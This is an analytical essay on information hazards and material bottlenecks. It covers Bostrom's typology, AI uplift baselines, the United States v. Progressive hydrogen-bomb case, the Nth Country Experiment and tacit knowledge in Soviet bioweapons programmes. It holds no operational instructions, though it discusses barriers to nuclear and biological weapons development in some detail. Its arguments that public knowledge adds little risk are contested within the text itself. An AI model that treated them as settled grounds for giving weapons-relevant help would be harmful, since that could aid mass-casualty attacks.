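# Information hazards and material bottlenecks: why published technical knowledge is hard to restrict, and what follows

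## What information hazards and material bottlenecks are

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, either because the information does harm directly or because it helps someone to do harm. A material bottleneck is a physical requirement, such as a scarce material or a facility, that stops a project even when the people behind it know what to do. Both ideas are central to a policy dispute, mainly about biological and nuclear weapons. Some technical knowledge that could help a weapon-maker is lawfully available to anyone in published sources, though finding and combining it may take effort. One side holds that restricting such knowledge gives little protection, and that governments should control materials, equipment and facilities instead. The other side holds that how easily people can find, understand and use published knowledge still matters a great deal.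 The dispute is decades old, but it has intensified since AI systems began to answer technical questions.

### Four kinds of information hazard

The usual definition of an information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread, when the information could do damage itself or "enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, even when it does harm. Calling a fact an information hazard is not by itself an argument for hiding it. Bostrom set out to catalogue harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, and thought that in many cases the best response is to proceed as though the hazard did not exist.

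Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form in which the information travels, and four of these forms bear on the dispute. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs, since the team can work out the rest. Sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to set others to work on it.

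An attention hazard persists even after everything is in print. Bostrom reasoned that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the promising ones, and anyone who publicly singles out a few shortens the search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When the Geneva protocols repudiated biological weapons, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own in the Second World War. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. AI developers now use the term too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry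 body, weighs the benefits of disclosure against "information and attention hazards" in a 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers*.

A template hazard works through imitation. Bostrom's example is a bad role model, whose behaviour other people may copy without noticing. Firms face a similar risk when a competitor copies how they organise their work.

"It is already public" is a good answer to concerns about a data hazard and a fair one to concerns about an idea hazard. It does not address attention hazards, which by definition include ideas and data that people already know. Bostrom called it a mistake to suppose that further discussion of a public idea can do no further harm.

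### Why it matters who learns it

How dangerous a fact is also depends on who can use it. Lewis and colleagues, researchers at Oxford and Johns Hopkins, note that even with perfect knowledge, only a state or something like one can build a nuclear weapon, whereas a single person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. In biology, money, time, equipment and practical skill all limit who can turn a finding into a threat. Information that would be harmless in the hands of a would-be bioterrorist can therefore be hazardous if a rogue state has it.

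The risk of sharing a fact also depends on how many people might misuse it and how skilled they are. A few highly capable groups probably know the easy facts already, or would soon find them, so sharing those facts widely adds little risk from these groups and may help everyone else. But if the worry is a large number of people with little skill, publicising even an easily rediscovered fact can help many who would never have worked it out alone. A good part of the disagreement over public knowledge probably depends on which of these two populations a person has in mind.

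Lewis and colleagues raise two further complications for treating knowledge and materials separately. Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and any one piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown. The hardest piece to find carries the most risk, and it may be a practical skill rather than an experimental result. Information can also substitute for other resources, so someone who lacks a resource may gain most from knowledge that makes up for it. They think biosecurity policy still concentrates on physical material even though information is increasingly the greater concern. This conflicts with the bottleneck argument, although their account of misusers' limits supports part of it.

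### Skill, supplies and uplift

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and pass on as text, figures or data, such as a bread recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words, such as a baker's feel for when dough has been kneaded enough. Libraries, search engines and chatbots readily deliver explicit knowledge, but people disagree about how much tacit knowledge these sources can convey. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that a written protocol is always an incomplete record of what its writers know, and that users must adapt it to local conditions before it works in a new place.

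The footprint of laboratory work is the space, equipment, supplies, people, time and repeated attempts it requires. A large footprint makes a project slow, costly and easier to notice, but a determined group may still complete it. A true bottleneck stops even a determined group. The standard example is fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it.

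Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task. If the chance is *p*₀ without the tool and *p*₁ with it, the uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents other uses of the word. RAND, a research organisation, has applied it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for differences between one version of a model and the next. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reserve "real uplift" for a gain in practical ability at the bench, not a gain in knowledge, such as being able to describe an experiment correctly.

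The baseline, *p*₀, is what the person could already do or find, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the baselines that AI companies had adopted by May 2025. OpenAI measured against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon against whatever research and tools are currently available to the public. A baseline that is updated over time measures what one new model adds, but each model may look like a small step from the last while the absolute level of help keeps rising, which the Forum calls a "shifting goalpost". A baseline fixed to one year avoids this problem but becomes increasingly out of date.

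### The argument, and who disputes which step

The case against restricting public knowledge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The information is already public.
2. Nobody can recall public information.
3. Physical work, not text, is what limits a would-be misuser.
4. So restricting the text protects little, and controls belong on physical things.

*Propaganda or Science*, a forum essay against banning open-weight AI models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), makes nearly this argument. Its "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that a model offers information people cannot easily get elsewhere. Its "Blocker Principle" calls for evidence that a lack of information is what holds weapon-makers back. The essay draws a comparison with the atomic bomb, arguing that a government need not censor physics textbooks if it can control refined uranium.

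AI developers rely on the same reasoning when they release models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open-weight model family, excludes biological weapons from its threat model for an attacker working at home, because making and keeping them takes specialised equipment. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI judged its model's contribution to biological-weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", and gave weight to real-world barriers outside the model. The first part of that judgement applies premise 1, but with a baseline that moves. Each open model that passes such a test becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many "immaterial" additions could add up to a large total.

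*Propaganda or Science* also illustrates premise 3 with numbers. If some other obstacle makes up 99.9% of the difficulty and missing knowledge only 0.1%, a model can remove only the 0.1%. This treats the obstacles as parts of a sum, but where a person must clear every obstacle to succeed, the chances multiply. Let *k* be the chance of clearing the knowledge hurdle and *m* the chance of then clearing all the physical ones, so that the chance of success is *k* × *m*. With invented values of 1 in 10 for *k* and 1 in 1,000 for *m*, the chance of success is 1 in 10,000. Perfect teaching raises *k* to 1 and the chance of success to 1 in 1,000. The risk can be accurately described as having risen tenfold or by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Which description should guide policy depends on how many people try and how bad a success would be. Teaching makes no difference only where *m* is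 zero, as for a bomb-maker with no fissile material. If Lewis and colleagues are right that information can substitute for other resources, better teaching may raise *m* as well.

Some people dispute premise 1. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the US Congress that certain steps involve knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". *Propaganda or Science*, an essay that quotes this testimony, objects that Anthropic did not publish the evidence behind it. The more common reply is to accept the premise but deny that much follows from it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that the relevant information is already online, but adds that AI systems let novices find it and adapt it to their situation faster than they could with internet searches alone. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Biosecurity and AI risks and opportunities*, responds to the "already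 public" point by citing the runaway success of chatbots. Presumably, the reasoning is that millions of people would not use a tool trained on public text if the text were just as useful without it. This is suggestive, but it shows only that ordinary users value the convenience. How much a chatbot would help someone attempting difficult laboratory work is a separate empirical question.

Hardly anyone denies premise 2, and the history of nuclear secrecy gives it some support. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, and Lewis and colleagues think the same of late secrecy, because a public dispute over whether to release a finding also draws attention to it. People disagree about whether the premise is relevant, since a policy can aim at something short of recall. Lewis and colleagues mention checking who gets access to particular information and not pointing out how someone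 might misuse a discovery, neither of which requires anyone to forget anything.

Specialists disagree about premise 3. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defends it. She argues that the main obstacles in past weapons programmes were building up tacit knowledge and making the many stages of a programme work together, and that access to technology was secondary. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) likewise urges analysts to study the whole chain, including materials, skills and laboratories, before drawing conclusions from a model's knowledge. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, however, Brent and McKelvey (2025) contend that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes this objection but still counts limited skill as a significant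 barrier for non-experts.

Defenders of premise 3 do not always notice a gap between it and the conclusion. "Physical work" covers both materials and skill, but a government can lock up or count only the materials. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that states can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, whereas biological threats start from substances that are abundant in nature, and one of the main barriers for a novice is the skill to carry out complex procedures. If skill is the barrier, the comparison with uranium is much weaker, and it matters whether a machine can teach that skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that export controls force a covert programme to buy from scattered suppliers whose goods may not work together, which creates new technical problems and exposes what the programme's staff do not know. On this view, physical controls work partly by making skill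 harder to acquire and apply, which offers one way to close the gap.

Some people favor controls on both information and materials rather than a choice between them. The nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks that RAND proposed in August 2026 include both managing access to information and disrupting access to materials, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A person can prefer controls on materials and still want some on information, if the extra protection outweighs the burden on researchers and everyone else who uses the knowledge for good.

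## Why published technical knowledge is hard to withdraw

Public knowledge is hard to withdraw for several reasons, some stronger than others. Nuclear weapons are a good test of them, because if restriction could work anywhere, it should have worked there. In 1945 the United States was the only country with the bomb, and Congress soon gave officials more power over nuclear information than over any other kind.

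### How information gets away

Nobody can recall a copy once someone else has it. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear work, asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 printed copies, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. Presumably this was possible because the publisher still had the copies. FAS (2021), the website of the Federation of American Scientists, describes one official's disclosures of nuclear facts, which were not reversed under more secretive successors because "they couldn't be". Since 1998 the Department of Energy's rules have allowed it to classify new information in a subject it had already declassified, but only if the information has not spread widely.

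Even if every copy of a publication could be withdrawn, other people could still work out the same thing. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, describes how physicists argued after 1945 that atomic weapons rested on "facts of nature", which scientists in any country could discover with enough resources. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, drew up a bomb design from public information to show that plutonium needed better protection. Rediscovery is likely but not certain. For example, German physicists during the war made a mistake in a measurement that American physicists had made correctly and withheld.

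Sometimes the most useful fact about a technology is that it is possible. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was "that the thing went off", and that the world's physicists learned more from this than they could have from anything else. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) quotes this testimony and makes the same point about every country that has sought the bomb since. This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and censorship cannot prevent it, because using the weapon reveals that it works. After Hiroshima, a government that started its own programme knew it was spending money on something possible.

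Readers can also combine facts scattered across many publications, each of which a censor may find harmless on its own. To prevent this, the censor would have to restrict a great many harmless fragments. But if combining the facts takes real work, then someone who publishes the finished combination adds something, even though every fact was already public. The Department of Energy appears to think so. When it released records of an experiment in which physicists designed a weapon from open sources, it blacked out the list of what they had read. Every item on the list was unclassified, so the department was probably protecting the selection.

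Finally, suppression can backfire, as it did with *Spycatcher*. The standard example is the singer Barbra Streisand's lawsuit over an online photograph that showed her house. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that the photograph had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her own lawyers. Within a month of the publicity, it had over 420,000.

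The risk of backfire is probably the weakest of the five reasons. Most famous cases of censorship are failures, because few people hear about the successes. Jansen and Martin themselves list tactics that censors use to limit outrage, starting with hiding the censorship. Public, contested suppression is much more likely to backfire than a librarian's quiet decision not to buy a book.

### The "born secret" rule

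The United States tried to deal with several of these problems by law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissile material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, whether or not that person works for the government, which is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". Other government information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Quist points out that private citizens could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it, because they lack a security clearance. The Act does not forbid having the idea, but it does forbid passing it on to people without authorisation.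 Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, a column in the *New York Law Journal*, noted that under this theory the government need not show that anyone leaked the information or had ever classified it. The prosecution must still show something about the speaker's state of mind, such as reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States.

In theory, the rule covers rediscovery and combination, because it applies however someone arrived at the information. It does nothing about copies already held abroad, and it cannot erase people's knowledge that the bomb works.

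In practice, the government has applied the rule mainly through requests. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium, and they did. Quist counts only one case in which the government took a private party to court for refusing to comply. The Department of Energy has since made the rule harder to apply to private work. Under the 1998 regulations, the energy secretary or the deputy secretary must personally decide, in writing, that privately produced information is Restricted Data. The first such decision was made in June 2001.

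Some lawyers and computer scientists are now asking whether the "born secret" rule applies to AI. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model which assembles restricted information from public sources could well be communicating it illegally, and that an open-weight model might itself be born secret if users can extract such information from it. They note that a government could not withdraw such a model after release. They doubt that information restrictions are the right tool, and suggest that governments may do better to intervene further downstream. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, is more favourable to the Atomic Energy Act and treats it as a precedent for classifying AI research.

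### United States v. Progressive

The one case that reached a court concerned Howard Morland, a freelance writer with a limited scientific background. Morland believed that official secrecy led citizens to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to experts, and he set out to find the remaining secret of the hydrogen bomb to build opposition to it. After two years of reading public sources and talking to physicists and former laboratory staff, he wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine.

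In February 1979 *The Progressive* sent the Department of Energy a copy of an article and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials decided that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. Robert Warren, the federal judge, granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). He knew of no earlier case in American history in which a court had stopped a publication this way.

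The defendants argued that any diligent person could find the same data in public sources. The government replied that some of the article's information had never been published, and that the rest became dangerous when the concepts were presented together. Warren largely agreed with the government. The article contained concepts that he could not find in the public literature, and he gave weight to the skill of telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

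Warren accepted that a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of capable scientists, so he did not think the article would let anyone build one at home. But he worried that for a medium-sized country it might be "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He also reasoned that a wrong injunction would damage press freedom but later courts could correct it, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war if publication led to one.

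In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction because "the secret is out". Their best evidence was two weapons reports that officials had declassified by mistake and that had then been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed everything the government was calling the essential secret. The defendants also produced newspaper and magazine articles that had appeared since March.

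Warren rejected both arguments. He ruled that an official's mistake does not legally put a document into the public domain, and staff had removed the reports as soon as they noticed the mistake. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or intelligence agent had read them. He found the press articles vague and speculative, but Morland's article accurate and complete.

The ruling on the library seems weak in practice, because a foreign agent who had copied the reports would still have them, whatever their legal status. The point about speculation is better, because a reader who finds ten guesses in print does not know which one is right. But the lawsuit itself gave anyone who later got hold of the article reason to be confident in it. The government submitted an affidavit from Hans Bethe, one of the country's leading physicists, stating that the manuscript described the essential design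 and operation of such weapons, and Warren's published opinions called the article accurate.

The injunction did not last. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and identified published sources for the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. A newspaper also printed a letter from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that disclosed the secret itself. The government then abandoned the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. The injunction had come on the day of the deadline for the May issue, so it delayed the article by about six months.

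Wellerstein thinks the government backed down when it looked as though it might lose, so no higher court ruled on the born-secret rule, which is still law. Reporters were bored when Morland finally presented the secret at a press conference.

All five reasons appear in this case, including the attention that suppression draws. The strongest lesson is probably that others can rediscover what is kept secret. If one outsider could work out the secret in two years, a government that already had a nuclear programme surely could too. Building a hydrogen bomb also required materials, experienced people and a large nuclear industry, and Wellerstein concludes that a lack of information was not what kept countries from building one.

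### The Nth Country Experiment

American analysts in the 1960s worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state might get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964, fifteen years before the Progressive case, the government's Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began testing a similar question by assigning a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The work ended in April 1967.

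Two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, started the project. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. They could read anything in the open literature and use unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid all contact with classified information. They still needed high security clearances, because under the born-secret rule anything useful they came up with would be classified immediately.

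Their task was to produce a "credible" design for a weapon powerful enough to affect a small nation's foreign relations. After about three person-years of work, they believed they had a design that was credible without a test. The project's summary report estimated that an Nth country would have to spend about $60 million, in the prices of the time, on plants to make the plutonium, and that running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. On these figures, the design was a very small part of the work needed to build such weapons.

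People often cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks the evidence doesn't justify this. Government reviewers had blacked out the passages that would show whether the design worked. In the remaining text, two laboratory critics reported that their calculations disagreed with the physicists', and wrote that confidence in the predicted result seemed "unwarranted". The only evidence of success that Wellerstein could find was Dobson's memory, decades later, of James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, telling him that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Wellerstein's hunch was that it would have made a small one, if any. He added that a paper design is nothing compared with producing the material and building the device.

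In January 2025, the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, released records that resolve some of this. They include a heavily censored account of the briefings that Dobson and Selden gave to officials in 1967 and 1968. Frank introduced the briefings by saying that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. This gives us an official statement from the time as well as a memory. Wellerstein's main doubt still stands, however, because both come from Frank and the evidence behind the statement is still secret. A State Department notice from the same period also describes the design as workable, but the official who wrote it had already heard the briefing.

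The new records show that the laboratory let the physicists communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could steer them with a facial expression. This makes it more believable that they relied on the literature. But they were also unusually able. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank also thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on understanding.

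At most, the experiment shows that very good physicists with a national laboratory's library and computers could make a lot of progress in three years. That is strong evidence that secrecy would not stop a determined state, but we can learn little from it about what an ordinary person could do with the same books.

### How many people can hiding a fact stop?

Restricting one source of a fact can stop only the would-be misusers who have no other route to it. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups would misuse the fact, and that 900 of them have another copy, know someone who can tell them, or can work it out. Hiding the source can then stop at most the other 100, or 10 percent. More generally, if a share *s* of would-be misusers has another route, hiding the source can stop at most a share 1 − *s*.

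The true figure will usually be lower. If the restriction leaks and keeps the fact from only half of those 100, it stops 5 percent of the people. Those who depend on a single source are also likely to be less capable. If each of the 900 has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually succeeding in doing harm, and each of the 100 has only a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected number of successes is 9 from the first group and 0.1 from the second. Even hiding the fact perfectly from the 100 would then remove only about 1 percent of the harm.

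All these numbers are invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on *s*. For governments with nuclear programmes, *s* may be close to 1 for almost any fact in the open literature. It could be much lower for a large population of people with little skill, which is the case Lewis and colleagues worried about.

The calculation also covers only one source at a time. If ten websites carry the same fact, removing any one of them stops almost nobody, but removing all ten might stop many people. This rarely helps a censor when the knowledge is already widely published, because the censor cannot remove every source. It matters more for a fact with only two or three sources.

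### Delay and friction

The best reply to this argument is that the calculation leaves out people who would be slowed down rather than stopped. The Nth Country physicists had another route to a weapon design, so they would be among the 900. But their route took three years, and a good article might have saved them much of that time.

In his March opinion, Warren accepted that other countries might get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but answered that there are times in history "when time itself may be very important". He argued that obvious ideas can be hard to find, citing a mistake French physicists made about chain reactions in the late 1930s. The point they missed looks elementary now, but no nuclear physicist noticed it for about a year. He also observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the United States first exploded one, implying that more would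 have it if the information were so easy to get.

Later events do not support his fear. Wellerstein reports that, with the possible exception of Israel, no new country developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, although the secret was by then in print. This evidence is not conclusive, since few countries were in a position to try. But it fits what Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He said that politics, cost, allies and enemies usually explain why states that sought the bomb succeeded or failed, and that written information usually does not. He thought the secrets were worth much less than the system implies, though he did not call them worthless.

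How much a delay in finding information matters depends on what else the project has to wait for. Suppose a country needs three years to design a weapon and six years to produce the fissile material, and does both at once. An article that cuts the design work to one year saves no time, because the country still has to wait for the material. If the material took only a month, the same article would bring the weapon forward by two years. Difficulty in finding information therefore matters most where the physical work is quick, so people who think that practical barriers in biology are low have more reason to care about it.

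The value of a delay also depends on what a government does with the time. Six months may be very valuable to a government that is about to close a gap in its defences, but worth little to one with no plan for using it.

Another argument for caution is that the adversary may change. Wellerstein describes how American officials long considered the technology of the 1940s too primitive to be worth protecting from other states. After the attacks of September 2001, terrorists became the main worry and the same information looked much more dangerous, but by then it was far too late to restrict it.

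### What secrecy costs

Restrictions also affect people who mean no harm. Phillips wanted to show that the government should guard plutonium better, and the government responded by classifying his work. Restricting warnings along with threats can leave defenders knowing less about their own weaknesses.

Secrecy can also hinder the people it is meant to protect. During the war, General Groves allowed staff to know only what they needed for their own jobs. According to Quist, this policy caused a significant delay at least once and may have come close to causing a nuclear accident at a plant in Oak Ridge. In a roundtable for RJISSF, an international security forum, Setty argued that officials have used nuclear secrecy to cover up failures that seriously harmed people and the environment. Secrecy is also expensive. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Restricted Data*, a review of Wellerstein's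 book on the subject, puts American spending on classification of all kinds at roughly $20 billion a year.

The harm to public debate is harder to measure. The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that citizens sometimes need technical details to discuss nuclear policy, though Warren could see no plausible reason why they would. Before President Truman ordered a crash programme in 1950, officials privately discussed two serious objections. American cities, many of them on the coast, were more vulnerable to such a weapon than Soviet ones, and building it would slow the production of atomic bombs. Wellerstein found that neither objection reached the public. Neither would have helped anyone to build a bomb, but both counted as technical, and officials found it hard in practice to say where technical information ended. Similarly, when Warren ruled on the *Progressive* defendants' request to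 lift the injunction, the government classified his opinion and did not allow them to read it.

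## What biological work requires beyond written instructions

Biology has no obvious equivalent of fissile material, and most equipment for growing and studying microbes has ordinary medical and industrial uses. So if practical work limits what people can do with published biology, scarce materials are probably not the main reason.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, gives the most developed account of why this might be. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. In her book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015), she argues that such weapons are slow, difficult and expensive to develop, and rarely turn out as well as the spending on them would suggest.

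Her explanation is that expertise is scarce. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she said that a nuclear programme must acquire both material and weapons-specific expertise, while a biological programme mostly has to acquire the expertise. She thinks analysts applied nuclear reasoning to biological weapons, noticed that the materials are easy to get, and wrongly concluded that the weapons are easy to make. Her view therefore only partly supports people who want governments to control materials instead of text.

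### The footprint

A biological project has to maintain its space, equipment and supplies for months or years. Reviewing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Philip Egert pointed out that a terrorist group would need a continuous supply of electricity for several years without anyone noticing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agreed that this could be an obstacle, but replied that power shortages were common in the Soviet Union too.

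Published articles show little of the time the work took. Egert gives the example of a controversial bird flu experiment, published in 2012 as an eight-page article. The researchers had spent ten years preparing for it and four more carrying it out, with a large team in one place.

Much laboratory time is spent on attempts that fail. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, describes biology as an apprenticeship, closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences. People improve by failing repeatedly beside someone more experienced. Living material makes failure more likely because a stray microbe multiplies and can ruin a whole culture, and a novice may not find out why for weeks. One reader of the essay, who had worked with DNA, thought this was slightly exaggerated and that basic coordination and first-year college science would be enough for most of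 the tasks. That objection applies to individual tasks, though, and combining them may be harder.

A weapons programme has to take an organism from research through production and testing to delivery, and each stage takes different skills. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts tend to look only at the first stage, where a new tool might help someone design an organism, and forget that the organism has to survive the later ones. The American and Soviet programmes both had organisms that failed partway through.

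As an illustration, if a project has ten stages and a team has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten right at the first attempt is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With a 50 percent chance at each stage, it is about 1 in 1,000. Real teams can repeat failed stages, so their chances of eventually succeeding are higher, but repetition takes time, uses up money and supplies, and gives other people longer to notice.

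Even people who have worked on biological weapons seem to forget how much the work involves. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, he first said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else they would need to know or another specialist they would need, and by the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same. The exercise may exaggerate the difficulty, since almost any task looks harder when its parts are listed, but it is still a good reason to distrust quick judgements that such work is easy, even from experts.

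Large budgets have not solved the problem. The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted about sixty years and cost an estimated $35 billion, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. It produced weapons, but spent its last two decades trying and failing to make new ones from genetically engineered organisms. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent in 1995, spent about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage.

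### Personal, communal and organisational knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher. According to *Tacit Knowledge as Factor* (Dennis, 2013), Polanyi became interested in it because he feared that states such as Nazi Germany and Stalinist Russia were endangering scientific freedom.

A written record can lack something important without anyone hiding it, as an example from physics shows. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality so high that Western scientists suspected they were made up. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and got the same high figures, using grease from human skin instead of animal fat. The British scientists then needed about a year of practice to match them, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley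 told Hear This Idea.

The British lacked one fact, which could have been published in a single sentence, and practice, which took a year even after the visit. The visit also proved that the result was possible. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this matters a good deal, because people will persist through many failures if they have seen someone else succeed.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that some tacit knowledge can become explicit, but objects when analysts treat all of it as tips that nobody has written down yet. She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge by who holds them.

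Personal knowledge belongs to one person, who has built it up over years and may not realize they have it. Other people usually acquire it by working alongside that person for a long time, and even then they may not be able to apply it elsewhere. A Belgian researcher spent about a year learning a single technique in a New York laboratory and mastered it there, but could not repeat it back in Belgium. The scientists involved thought a difference in the local water might have been the reason.

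Communal knowledge is spread across a team. Each member knows only part of how the work gets done, and the knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this sensible at the time, but later concluded that it could backfire at institutes where the important knowledge was communal, because it kept the teams together and in practice. Vogel also warned, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, that how such knowledge spreads remains poorly understood.

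Organisational knowledge lies in an institution's habits and in how it divides work. Those habits determine whether a problem reaches somebody who can solve it.

Expertise is also narrow. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new institute, Vector, with leading virologists. Even with training from experienced weapons scientists, they needed about five years to learn the work. Veterans of the American programme, which started from nothing, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took about two decades to understand its organisms well enough. Skill with one organism does not carry over easily to another, so a group that switches organisms must repeat much of its learning.

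She cites a similar figure for nuclear weapons, where a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a weapons physicist. The young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment produced a paper design in less time. This suggests that able people can learn weapons design from books, and that much of the difficulty is in other parts of the work.

### A plant that had the instructions

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main historical case is useful because the people in it already had the documents. A Russian institute had developed an anthrax weapon, and the Soviet authorities wanted a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce it. The plant received samples and about 400 pages of documentation, but its staff tried for two years and failed. Members of the original team then came to work with them and filled the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, people and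 surroundings still took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

The exact dates are uncertain. NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, a profile of the plant by a nonprofit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, dates the transfer of core specialists to between 1984 and 1987 and the finished weapon to 1988. This roughly fits her account, although elsewhere she placed the end of the work in the early 1980s. According to the profile, equipment moved with the specialists, so the plant may have lacked equipment as well as skill.

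The 400 pages needed adapting, as any protocol does in a new place, but authors seldom record why they made each choice. Readers need much of that missing understanding to work out which steps to change.

This is strong evidence that written instructions are not enough by themselves, because the plant also had samples, trained staff and the backing of a superpower. It is weaker evidence about what a small group could do, because the plant was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale, and a smaller project might avoid some of the difficulties that brings. For the first two years, the staff also lacked knowledge, among other things, and they would presumably have finished sooner if they could have got some of it from a source other than a visiting team.

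Nuclear programmes have also struggled to use documents obtained from others. Soviet physicists set aside their own bomb design for the American one, which they had from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still had to redo the calculations and laboratory work they had hoped to skip. Libya obtained a bomb design and centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from a Pakistani-led smuggling network, but had nobody who knew how to use the centrifuges, which stayed in their delivery crates. The same sort of document was far more useful to the Soviet physicists than to Libya because they could check what they had received.

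### Why secrecy makes learning harder

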